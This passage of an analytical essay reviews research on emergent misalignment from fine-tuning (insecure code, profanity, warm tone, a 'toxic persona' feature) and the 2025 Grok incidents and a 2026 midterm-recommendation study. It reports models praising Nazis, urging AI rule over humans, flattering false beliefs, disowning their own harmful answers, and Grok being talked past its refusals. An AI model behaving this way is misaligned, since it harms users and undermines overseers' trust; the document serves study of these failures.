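The idea could still apply to views that conflict more directly with what a model has learned, such as the claim that fraud decided the 2020 US election. A developer could check for such a conflict before training by applying a probe to the model's activations. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) trains probes on uncontroversial true and false statements and applies them to 360 contested political claims while the model plays a liberal or a conservative. The same probes could score how strongly the model already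 represents each argument in a dataset as true. If political datasets with lower scores produced more extreme models, the developer would have a reason to leave out the lowest-scoring arguments, which a careful advocate would probably leave out anyway.

### What calm text leaves open

Fine-tuning on calm text probably keeps a model's tone calm. Graham and colleagues didn't score hostility, but Econ-Right's printed answers about race are in the same measured prose as its training examples. A developer who replaces angry posts with dry essays could therefore end up with a model that is more polite but just as extreme, like the calm extremist in the opening chapter. Toxicity classifiers are most likely to miss this kind of output.

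The researchers didn't train another copy of the model on angry arguments for the same economic positions. The experiment therefore shows that calm text isn't enough to prevent extremism, but not whether it makes a model less extreme than angry text would.

Which extreme views a model picks up also seems to depend on the kind of speaker its training examples suggest. Econ-Right went along with race science when a prompt presented it academically, but resisted conspiracy theories. Food-Pseudo accepted challenges to mainstream opinion from both the left and the right. Developers should therefore test for the extreme views typical of the speaker their examples suggest, as well as for slurs and threats.

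The researchers kept social topics out of the economics answers so that any spillover would be easy to see. As a result, the training data had no examples of the right-leaning economist rejecting a racial theory or the left-leaning one condemning political violence. A developer has no reason to leave those gaps. Adding a few dozen answers in which the same economist argues for free markets and also defends equal rights would test whether the model stops producing extremist views that were absent from its training answers.

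## Fine-tuning that changes tone or conduct and leaves opinions alone

Training on the slanted economics answers made some models more extreme, even though the answers were calm. The reverse test is to train a model on text that has no political slant but is crude or gives harmful advice, then check its opinions. If extreme views appear, the link runs in both directions, and a developer has to consider the tone and conduct in the training examples as well as the opinions.

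### Two thousand answers with swearing added

*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, a single researcher's online write-up, is the most direct test of a crude tone. The researcher had Llama 3.1 8B write about random Wikipedia topics, and a second model added frequent swearing to each answer while keeping the facts. Two models then rejected any rewrite that insulted the reader, demeaned a people or place, or added speculation, which left about 2,000 answers. The researcher fine-tuned one copy of Llama on these and another on the original polite answers.

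Both copies then answered the standard questions for detecting emergent misalignment. For example, the user asks what the model would do as ruler of the world, offers to grant it a wish, or just says they are bored. A judge model rated each answer's alignment with human values from 0 to 100.

The researcher read the 75 answers from the swearing copy that the judge had rated worst. Most were crude but harmless, such as a wish for the FBI's files on the rock band the Doors. Two were selfish and ten were clearly malicious, while the polite copy gave no malicious answers. One of the swearing copy's nastier answers demanded help tracking down a woman who had left the speaker and described her in degrading sexual terms. The researcher concluded that all 75 answers suited a person who swears a lot, and that even the harmful ones sounded like an unpleasant human rather than a cartoon villain.

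Many of the model's plans for ruling the world were far left, including a global minimum wage, a near-total ban on fossil fuels, and extreme redistribution of wealth. The model generated arguments based on the policies' benefits, similar to those a sincere person on the far left might make. These policies are radical but not extreme in the sense used here.

This is weak evidence that swearing moves a model to the left. The write-up includes no count of these answers and no comparison with the polite copy's plans. Many models lean left to begin with, and asking what a ruler of the world would do invites sweeping policies. The training may only have made the model blunter about opinions it already tended to express.

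The evidence that training on crude language also made the model somewhat hostile is a little better. The screening was meant to remove insults to the reader, but the trained model still insulted a bored user while offering to help. We would expect this if models infer what kind of person is speaking, since people who swear in every answer are probably also more likely to insult others. But the researcher checked only 30 of the screened examples by hand, so some insults may have remained in the training data.

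The experiment used one small model, which also became less coherent. Only the worst-rated answers were read by hand, so the overall rate of malice can't be reliably estimated. Swearing may also have no special effect. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned the same Llama model on two other kinds of odd but harmless text. The share of its coherent answers that counted as misaligned was 5.88% after training on unpopular aesthetic tastes and 4.52% after training on toilet-related themes. A study of crude political text would need a comparison model trained on something equally unusual but inoffensive.

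### Judges that mark down swearing

The profanity experiment also showed that judge models can be biased against crude language. The first judge gave 10 out of 100 to a crude but harmless description of the Svalbard seed vault. The researcher switched to another judge and told it to ignore profanity and rate only the substance. These changes reduced the bias, but answers with a gruff or sassy tone still tended to lose points.

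The judge's instructions still began with a warning that the evaluated model might be harmful, which may have encouraged low ratings. Gupta and colleagues criticise this kind of leading phrase. When they rescored one set of answers with different judges and cut-offs, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, so two studies that report 5% and 10% may have found the same behaviour.

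Swearing is also associated with toxicity in human labels. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026), the presence of profanity alone had a rank correlation of 0.46 with annotated toxicity. For a judge trained on such labels, swearing is some evidence of toxicity, but it is unreliable evidence when the model being judged swears about everything.

The polishing study suggests that trying to solve this by having a model clean up the answers before the judge sees them would also hide real hostility. Removing profanity also removed much of the information about toxicity. Llama 3.1 8B declined to rewrite 7.5% of the messages in the toxicity dataset, nearly all of them at the hostile or explicit end, so the cleaned-up set would lack many of the answers that matter most.

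It would be safer to measure the bias on pairs of answers that differ only in swearing:

penalty = average score of the plain versions − average score of the versions with swearing

If a judge deducts 20 points for crude language, a 20-point gap between a crude socialist model and a polite one is not evidence that the crude one holds worse views. The profanity dataset already contains pairs of crude and polite text, so this penalty would be easy to measure.

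### Warm and cold tones

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) ran a larger test of tone. They took 3,667 pairs of messages from real chatbot conversations and had a model make each reply warmer without changing its content. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, on the warmer replies.

Warmth raised the models' error rates by an average of 7.43 percentage points on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories. The increase was 5.2 points on the conspiracy questions alone. The warm models were also more likely to agree with false beliefs, and when users stated one, the gap in error rates between warm and original models grew to 11 points. Both kinds of model refused harmful requests at similar rates, so weakened safeguards are unlikely to have caused the extra errors.

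Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on cold versions of the replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. This shows that the harm came from warmth rather than from fine-tuning on restyled text in general. The finding also fits the food-safety result, in which a friendly wellness voice made a model less willing to correct users but a scientific voice did not.

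Ibrahim and colleagues did not test political opinions, and their cold style was curt rather than contemptuous. Their results still matter to a developer who wants to replace angry political posts with friendly ones. A warm restrictionist model might be more likely to agree when a user brings up a conspiracy theory about immigrants. If so, it could pass a test for hostility while still endorsing fringe beliefs.

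Style training can also change how often a model answers. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes a model trained on features such as length, formatting and register. The training changed the amount of bias in the model's output, mostly by changing the share of questions it answered. A model with a blunter tone may likewise seem more political simply because it stops declining political questions. Researchers should report both the average stance and how many questions each model answered.

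### Emergent misalignment from insecure code

Training on bad conduct has much larger effects than training on a crude tone. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered only with code that had a security flaw and no comment to warn the user. As expected, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests.

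The fine-tuned GPT-4o also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Its answers included claims that AIs should enslave humans, a suggestion to hire a hitman to deal with an unwanted husband, and praise for Nazi ideology. A fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time. These rates come from questions chosen to bring out such behaviour, so they don't predict how often an ordinary user would see it.

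The researchers trained three kinds of comparison model:

- One kind learned from secure code.
- Another learned to comply with harmful requests.
- A third learned from the same insecure code, but the user in the examples asked for it for a benign reason, such as teaching a class.

None of the comparison models became misaligned in the same way. The third comparison is the most informative because the code was identical and only the apparent intent had changed. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model responds to what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions, and Marks and colleagues agree.

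Politeness training and other post-training do not seem to fully explain the misalignment, because a base model, which had no post-training, also became misaligned after learning insecure code. However, the model answered every question with code, so the researchers had to embed their questions in a web-programming task, and some of its answers were hard to classify.

Training on number sequences alone can make a model misaligned. Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be evil and had it continue number sequences, then trained GPT-4o on the sequences without those instructions. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The trained model gave misaligned answers mainly when a question had the same format as the training examples. Similarly, a model trained on political tweets might seem harmless in ordinary conversation and show its fringe traits only when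 a user asks for a tweet, so a developer should test it in both formats.

Some questions also seem more likely than others to draw misaligned answers after fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), the original model's activations on a question helped predict how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answer would be. A political model that behaves well on a dozen questions could therefore still behave badly on others.

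### The toxic-persona feature

At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues studied what changes inside a model when it becomes misaligned. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car repair, and all became broadly misaligned. Copies trained on correct advice about the same subjects did not.

The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 2.1 million features. The search had four steps:

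1. Run the original and misaligned models on the same 44 questions and record how active each feature is.
2. Keep the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after the bad training.
3. Steer with each of these, and select the ten that most strongly increase misalignment when added to the original model and reduce it when subtracted from the misaligned ones.
4. Read the documents that activate those ten features most, to work out what they represent.

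The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues named "toxic persona", responded to toxic speech, usually in quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded to prompts that give a model a persona to play in order to get around its safeguards. Strengthening the feature in the original GPT-4o raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 57%, and those answers were in the style of a comically evil character. Weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

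This is good causal evidence for speaker inference, because one feature tied to a type of character influenced answers on many subjects. The feature was also more specific than general badness, since strengthening it increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors.

Several of the other nine features represented sarcasm, which is partly a matter of tone. Strengthening one for sarcasm and satire in reported speech made 38% of the answers misaligned. This suggests that a sarcastic tone, which is common in political posts, can bring bad conduct with it. However, the feature may also represent the content of satire, which often recommends things the writer doesn't believe in.

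The measure of misalignment covered malice towards humans and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, but not political lean. So the experiment can't show whether the toxic persona is left-wing, right-wing or has any consistent politics. It also doesn't show that conservative or socialist text activates the feature. A developer with access to a model's activations could check whether such text does by running calm and angry arguments from both sides through the model. If only the angry arguments activated the feature, that would suggest the problem is the manner rather than the stance.

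### Whether there is a single bad persona

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found that harmful fine-tuning leads some models to describe themselves as misaligned but not others, depending on the training data. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and asked each model whether a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned AI fitted it better. If harmful training simply made a model adopt an evil character, every model should have chosen the misaligned description.

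Models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the aligned one. But when the researchers took the worst of ten answers to each question, the security model gave a harmful answer to 97% of the questions, the legal model to 92% and the code model to 65%.

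The models that described themselves as aligned also tended to disown their harmful answers. When shown one of its own answers beside an alternative, the insecure-code model picked its own 14% of the time if that answer was harmful and 97% of the time if it was harmless. In a preliminary look at activations, the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-description were nearly at right angles, so training can apparently change one and leave the other mostly alone.

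Asking a political model about itself is an unreliable test, because the model could call itself a fair-minded moderate and still write contemptuous answers about immigrants or landlords.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, looked at which kinds of behaviour get worse. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and measured eight behaviours with 3,202 test items. They excluded items on the same subject as the training data, so that a model trained on bad financial advice got no credit for giving more of it. Each change is a fraction of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

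shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model stereotypes people in 20% of its answers before training and 40% after, the shift is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25.

For 12 of the 13 datasets, the researchers also trained a matched control on good answers to the same prompts. The control for the thirteenth, insecure code, was trained on secure code with mostly different prompts. The table gives the average shifts.

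| Behaviour | Bad answers | Good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 |
| Anti-human sentiment | 0.232 | 0.002 |
| Abusive or toxic content | 0.213 | −0.001 |
| Dangerous content | 0.175 | −0.016 |
| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 0.042 | −0.021 |
| Average | 0.233 | −0.023 |

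The controls make this the best evidence that harmful content, rather than fine-tuning itself, causes the spread. Capability losses were too small to explain the gap. The result is also consistent with the small effects that Gupta and colleagues found for odd but harmless text, because the good answers here were both harmless and ordinary.

The eight behaviours mostly rose and fell together, and a single dimension explained 77.5% of the variation in their shifts. This supports the idea of a general bad character, though the details differed. Averaged across the models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions but raised discrimination by 0.18, which a developer who used only those questions would have missed.

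The average shift also varied a lot between models. It was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, but 0.079 and 0.001 for the two newest, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B. This doesn't show that newer models are immune. Gemma-4-31B still became considerably more deceptive, and the training method may have been less effective on Qwen3.8-27B because it left parts of that model's unusual architecture unchanged.

### What carries over to political views

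Fine-tuning a model on bad conduct can also give it extreme views. Besides the praise of Nazi ideology, Domingues and colleagues found that the trained models agreed more often with toxic statements about groups of people, with a shift of 0.243. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a model trained on risky financial advice recommended absolute censorship to limit political diversity. For most of these models, the fine-tuning data contained little or nothing about politics.

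These studies don't show that training a model to behave badly moves it towards an ordinary political stance. Praising Nazis and planning for AI to rule humanity don't imply a position on income tax, and the studies didn't track opinions on such questions. The model may give extreme answers just because it is imitating a villain. A hostile model might endorse the worst ideas of both the left and the right, depending on what the user asks.

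Domingues and colleagues' benchmark provides some evidence for this kind of flexibility. One of its tests measures whether a model tailors its political answers to the user's stated affiliation. Bad training increased this tendency by 0.248 but barely changed how often the model abandoned a correct answer when challenged. A badly behaved model could therefore sound more conservative to conservatives and more liberal to liberals. Averaging its answers to the two groups would hide the change, so a stance test should include users who state their politics as well as users who don't.

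The benign-request control also strengthens the earlier objection to Cooper's argument about "anti-woke" models. It suggests that the damage comes from betraying the user, and arguing for fewer visas or higher taxes doesn't betray the user.

Political writers can also mistreat their readers, for example by inventing crime figures, misquoting opponents or giving supporters dangerous legal advice. Such writing is closer to insecure code than any opinion is. A developer who screens a political dataset only for slurs would leave it in, and it might do more than occasional swearing to bring out a bad persona. None of these studies compared the two, but a simple experiment could. A researcher could take one set of arguments for a policy, make one copy with swearing added and another with invented evidence, and train a separate model on each of the three versions. Scoring stance, hostility and extremity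 separately would show whether swearing or invented evidence does more to make the model extreme.

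## What happened when xAI moved Grok to the right

In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI tried to move its chatbot, Grok, to the right while the public was using it. Grok answers questions privately in an app and publicly on X, the social network Musk also owns, where users tag @grok in a thread. The timeline supports a less sweeping conclusion than the one many people drew from Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, which was that a right-wing model will pick up the far right's worst beliefs.

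### Complaints and patches

One of Musk's main reasons for founding xAI in 2023 was to counter left-wing bias, according to *MechaHitler*, a video documentary by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Successive versions of Grok were still more left-wing than he wanted. In February 2025, Grok 3 answered that Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty, and xAI added a line to the system prompt to stop such answers. Another line, added two days later, told Grok to ignore sources that accused either man of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that when users noticed, an xAI engineer blamed a colleague who had come from OpenAI and said the company had reverted the change.

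In May, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, animals or taxes. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, and promised to publish its prompts and review future changes. In a reply that Czopek quotes, Grok called the baseless claim "highly debated" but added that South African officials and courts had called it imagined. The change had forced a topic on Grok without making it fully endorse the claim. Grok also took an extreme position in sober language that month, before the July posts, when it expressed doubt about how many Jews the Nazis murdered.

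In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and announced a much bigger fix. Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then be retrained on the result (Axios, *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale*, 2025). Musk also asked X users for politically incorrect but true statements to use as training material. Czopek found that the replies included many falsehoods, such as the claim that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. A public appeal like this is a poor way to sample a view because it mostly attracts people with strong feelings. It is unclear whether xAI trained on any of the replies.

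Musk announced on 4 July that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". By 7 July, Grok's published prompt told it to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as long as it could substantiate them.

### The partisan replies that came first

Users noticed a shift to the right before the Hitler posts made news. Grok told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported this at 7:53 a.m. Pacific time on 8 July. According to 80,000 Hours' reconstruction, the thread that set off the worst antisemitic posts began at about 8 a.m.

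These early replies were partisan but civil. When the same user asked whether electing more Republicans would be bad, Grok answered no but warned that Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, risked overreach on rights. If Grok's replies had stayed like this, it would have been a fair example of a model that takes a side without adopting the views of that side's extremists.

It had gone a little further than that, though. *No, Grok, No*, a blog post Mowshowitz published the following day, describes another exchange from before the worst posts. A user asked leading questions about who puts subversive themes in films. Grok answered that Jewish executives dominated the big studios and repeated theories, attributed to "critics", about their motives. The answer was written in a dry, encyclopedic tone, and a toxicity classifier might well have let it through.

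The cause of this first shift is uncertain. One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it was the new prompt. But a user in the thread about Democrats pointed out that the published prompt had not changed, and suspected the system that finds sources for Grok. Another poster in Mowshowitz's collection noted that xAI had recently removed lines telling Grok to be cautious about X posts and web results, and that Musk's remarks also suggested fine-tuning. So xAI may have changed the prompt, the sources and the model within a few days.

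### Sixteen hours in July

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the code behind Grok's X account added old instructions that xAI had shelved. Polish users noticed first. Grok had answered political questions neutrally and ignored provocation the day before, but now it joined in with vulgar abuse of a Polish politician.

Later that morning, a troll account with a Jewish-sounding name gloated about children who had died in a Texas flood. When a user asked Grok to identify the person in a screenshot, Grok named the account and added an antisemitic remark about the surname. Over the next few hours it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler", denied the Holocaust and wrote violent sexual fantasies about a left-wing commentator. xAI switched off Grok's text replies at 3:13 p.m.

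Nobody knows what share of Grok's replies that day were hateful. People shared the worst ones, and Mowshowitz points out that a message to Grok can contain instructions that don't show up in a screenshot. Grok was also inconsistent, praising Hitler when baited and then calling him a genocidal monster when asked to follow up. Mowshowitz notes that it still blamed Trump's cuts to the National Weather Service for deaths, a claim that a committed far-right propagandist would be unlikely to make.

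### What xAI blamed

xAI published its explanation a few days later, and it did blame instructions to match the tone of posts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the key part. The company had tested the old instructions by removing parts of them and traced the behaviour to three:

- Grok was to tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
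- It was to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its reply.
- It was to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put an engaging answer ahead of its core values and to reinforce any leaning a user had already expressed in the thread, including hate speech. The company removed the old code, reworked the system and published the new prompt.

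xAI blamed shelved lines that were not in its published prompt. The published instruction on political incorrectness asked for substantiation, while the shelved one mentioned only giving offence. People who read the published prompt on 8 July and found it fairly harmless were therefore judging the wrong text, even though xAI had promised in May to publish its prompts.

xAI also stated that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in the words that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes. That could be true in the sense that the update didn't change the model. It doesn't follow that any other model would have reacted in the same way to the same three lines.

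### What each explanation predicts

Musk first attributed the hateful posts to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts". PC Gamer reported that he later blamed a "system prompt regression" that had let people manipulate Grok. Observers proposed several other causes. The explanations are easier to compare if we ask, for each one, where hateful posts should have appeared and what should have stopped them.

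| Proposed cause | Where hateful posts should appear | What should stop them |
|---|---|---|
| The shelved instructions | Only in versions with those lines, and mostly in hostile threads | Removing the lines |
| Too much compliance | Only where users push for them | Teaching Grok to refuse |
| Retrieval of X posts and memes | Only in versions that read X, and more often as screenshots spread | Restricting the searches |
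| Too little safety training | In any version, whenever users provoke it | More training, or a filter on the output |
| A learned link between right-wing views and the fringe | In every version that takes right-wing views, even in calm threads | Retraining |

The timing suggests that the shelved instructions were the cause. Grok's manner changed within hours of the update, and Mowshowitz notes that by all reports the private version of Grok behaved normally while the public one did not. A link stored in the model's weights should have affected both, assuming they ran on the same model. How the episode ended is weaker evidence, because xAI also announced a hate speech filter and temporarily switched off the replies.

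The instructions also explain behaviour that had little to do with right-wing politics. Maginative reported that Turkey blocked some of Grok's posts after it insulted President Erdoğan, who is a conservative. The sexual fantasies don't belong to any political programme either. A model that copies the tone of hostile threads would produce all of this. The thread on 8 July seems to have acted like the tweets in an experiment by Nudo and colleagues, where including 30 of a user's tweets in the prompt made some models ruder than the tweets themselves.

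Compliance with users' requests clearly played a part. Grok at first refused to write about assaulting the commentator, then did so when users framed the request as a hypothetical. But compliance can't explain everything, since Engadget reports that Grok made some of the Nazi references without being asked to. For example, it made the remark about the surname when the user had only asked who the person was.

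Retrieval may explain why Grok's posts got worse during the day. 80,000 Hours suggests that if Grok searched X while writing its replies, it would have found screenshots of its most scandalous answers, which could have reinforced the character. This is plausible but unconfirmed. Counting hateful replies by the hour would help to test it, since with a fixed prompt and no retrieval, the rate should rise only if the questions were also getting nastier.

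A lack of safety training would have made all of this easier, and it is one reason a bad prompt did so much damage. According to 80,000 Hours, Grok had received much less safety training than other companies' models, which are themselves vulnerable to role-play tricks. But Grok's training was presumably weak on 6 July too, so it can't explain why the trouble began when it did.

The learned link is the hardest cause to rule out because it could have worked together with the prompt. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Nazis, so that content must have come from the threads, from searches or from Grok's training. According to 80,000 Hours, the shelved instructions also called Grok "maximally based". "Based" is internet slang, especially common on the online right, for someone who says what they think without caring who objects. A model that infers what kind of person is speaking could take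 that word, together with a willingness to offend, as a sign of a far-right forum user. xAI didn't include the phrase in the three lines it blamed, but it gave no figures for how much each line had contributed.

Mowshowitz doubted at the time that a prompt could be enough. He was confident that adding the public line about political incorrectness to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar, and presumed that xAI had fine-tuned Grok badly. He didn't yet know about the shelved lines, which were stronger. But his comparison with other models is good, and anyone with access to those models could still test it with the full set of instructions.

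I think the shelved instructions most likely set off the episode, users and perhaps searches made it worse, and the hateful material came partly from the model's training. But the lines xAI blamed were mostly about manner, such as being offensive, engaging and similar in tone to the people around Grok, and none were about favouring lower taxes or less immigration. The episode is therefore weak support for the claim by Cooper (2025) that anti-woke training activates every antisocial association. It does show that an instruction to offend one's opponents can very quickly lead a model to express extremist views.

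### Musk's complaint about the data

On 12 July, Musk gave a different diagnosis from the company's. He posted that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both a caricature of a woke chatbot and the one that had praised Hitler. He said several hours of work on the system prompt had not solved the problem because there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". A day later he added that the internet held a vast amount of left-wing rubbish, much less right-wing rubbish, and little in between, since the right "doesn't write very much". Maginative reported both posts.

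Bad data can't be the whole explanation for what happened on 8 July, because the data didn't change that night. Musk may have been thinking of the broader problem of getting a model to lean neither way, and there his complaint about the data is partly right. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all the training datasets described earlier. But a large pretraining corpus still contains plenty of right-leaning text, and the imbalance was worst in the post-training data, which is small enough for a company to fix.

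A poster called Roon made a similar point in the discussion that Mowshowitz collected. Roon argued that a prompt can push a model to the right, but the result is "a clownish insecure bundle of internal contradictions", because the prompt doesn't change habits such as writing style and general outlook. Doing it properly, in Roon's view, would take good fine-tuning data, perhaps thousands of tasteful answers to touchy questions. Roon offered no test of these claims. Bućan and colleagues moved several models, including Grok 4.3, a long way with prompts, but their questionnaire couldn't measure whether a model comes across as clownish, so their result is compatible with Roon's view.

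### Grok 4 and what it searched for

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the posts. Within a week the company had to correct two more faults, which Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, documented on 15 July. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the internet, found the viral meme and gave the Hitler nickname as its own. When users asked what it thought about a topic, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company.

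The surname fault is the clearest evidence that retrieval alone can bring in fringe material. It happened in the new model, after xAI had traced the July posts to the shelved instructions, and the question that triggered it was not political.

The other fault shows how a model can acquire a stance that nobody gave it directly. Grok 4 inferred which opinions it should hold from who had made it, a form of speaker inference that included searching for its owner's posts. If those posts had included a conspiracy theory, the same reasoning could have led Grok to repeat it.

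xAI dealt with both faults in the prompt. One new line told Grok to base its answers on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them, to which xAI later added the words "even when asked". These lines are narrower than the ones that had failed. They tell Grok where to look, not what sort of character to be.

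### Where Grok stood after 2025

xAI's changes did not make Grok sound conservative to most people. According to Stanford GSB, Stanford researchers gave 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left. The study covered models released by late summer 2025, and raters judged Grok the most left-wing of all, according to Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture*, a post by one of the researchers. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* covers a Washington Post comparison that also found that every chatbot tested, including Grok, leaned left.

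Conservatives noticed as well. In November 2025 a writer for the conservative site PJ Media (2025) showed Grok a ballot with California's Proposition 50, a redistricting measure that Democrats supported, and Grok recommended voting yes. That is only an anecdote, but it can be compared with a later version's response to a similar request. Between the two responses, Fox News reported that Musk and X were promoting a beta of Grok 4.20 as the least "politically correct" model.

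### The midterm test

In October 2026, the research studio Convovo, led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to pick candidates in the US midterm elections. Both models had web search switched on. The prompt named a race, asked whom to vote for, and told the model to name one candidate without hedging. Convovo ran the prompt three times for each of 479 races, collecting 1,437 answers per model.

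Headlines reported that Grok picked the Republican 92% of the time and GPT picked the Democrat 97% of the time. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) uses the study's public data to show that those percentages leave out refusals and votes for other candidates. The full counts are below.

| Answer | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 952 | 29 |
| Democrat | 86 | 1,082 |
| Anything else | 24 | 13 |
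| Refused to choose | 375 | 313 |
| Republican share of all answers | 66% | 2% |
| Democratic share of all answers | 6% | 75% |

The lean is still very large in both models, and it often overrode the politics of the district. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report on the study, Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts, and GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican ones.

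A forced choice measures how consistently a model leans, not how strongly. A model that rated the Republican slightly better in every race would pick Republicans every time, and so would a model that treated all Democrats as traitors. GPT's 97% is likewise not evidence of left-wing extremism.

OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and a prompt that explicitly demanded a recommendation, so it didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. This is a fair point about ordinary users, since the consumer apps for both models declined to answer the question. It is less persuasive as a defence of the model, because Parikh later got recommendations out of both apps with simple workarounds, and they mostly matched the earlier results. Developers who build products on these interfaces would also get the model without the app's settings.

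### Where Grok's lean comes from

The sources Grok read before answering had a clear conservative slant. Its search results included a Christian conservative voter guide for 39% of its answers, the site of the conservative campaign group Turning Point Action for 23%, and X for 41%, alongside nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. Grok looked up immigration, taxes, crime and energy, while GPT looked up healthcare and abortion. Grok was more likely than GPT to search for both candidates.

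Parikh then reran 30 races without search, this time giving the models the candidates' names. GPT still picked the Democrat in 24 of them. Grok refused in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. A larger test without search covered all 479 races three times each. Grok refused every time in 441 races, and GPT did so in 43. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is in its weights, while Grok's comes from its pattern of searching.

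That conclusion may go too far in Grok's case. A refusal doesn't show which candidate a model would favour, and three answers are too few to establish a Democratic lean. 林 also points out that the larger test removed the search and added the candidates' names and parties at the same time. And Grok wrote its own search terms, so a lean in the weights could well be why it looked up crime instead of healthcare. Parikh suspects that both models were searching for reasons to support a preference they already had.

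Hidden instructions are another possibility. Every request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens of extra input that the researchers had not written and could not see. This input might be routine text, such as a description of Grok's tools, or it might contain political guidance. The shelved prompt of July 2025 is a reason not to assume that xAI publishes everything Grok receives.

The wording of the question also seems to matter. For *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models a simple, open question about each of the 35 Senate races every day for 18 days before the election, and collected more than 15,750 answers. Grok used the *New York Times* more than any other news outlet. This doesn't contradict Convovo's figures, since a voter guide is not a news outlet and Grok may consult both. But it suggests that Grok isn't confined to conservative sources, and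 that it may consult different pages when pressed for a recommendation than when asked for information.

### Whether the fringe is gone

Grok 4.7's picks look partisan but not extremist. The sources it used most in the midterm test were mainstream conservative ones, apart from X, which carries almost every kind of content. It was also more likely to recommend the Democrat when the Republican faced a scandal such as claims of sexual harassment, so its preference had limits. The published accounts of the study mention no slurs, threats or praise for dictators, and journalists would probably have led with any they found.

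That is still weak evidence, because Convovo counted votes and did not score hostility or extremity. Grok could have recommended a Republican with a summary of tax policy or with contempt for immigrants, and the count would be the same. The test also covered only elections, so it would not have elicited anything like the calm answers about Jewish film executives that Grok gave to leading questions in 2025.

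An audit of fringe beliefs would need questions like those. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) is a partial example. For each state, ISD gave six companies' models, including Grok 4.3, 15 ordinary questions about voting and five adversarial prompts about past controversies or disputed claims. A similar set could cover race, religion and political violence, with leading questions from the left as well as the right.

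Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Musk had Grok produce as a "non-woke" alternative to Wikipedia, offers a little evidence on accuracy. Williams, a commentator quoted by Hvylya, finds it "generally pretty reliable", especially compared with Musk's own posts. Williams argues that xAI is under pressure to keep even an anti-woke model factual, because its huge and varied customer base would leave if its models misinformed them. This is one person's impression, not a systematic check of the articles or their sources. Hostility would also be harder to notice in an encyclopedia's house style than in a reply on X.

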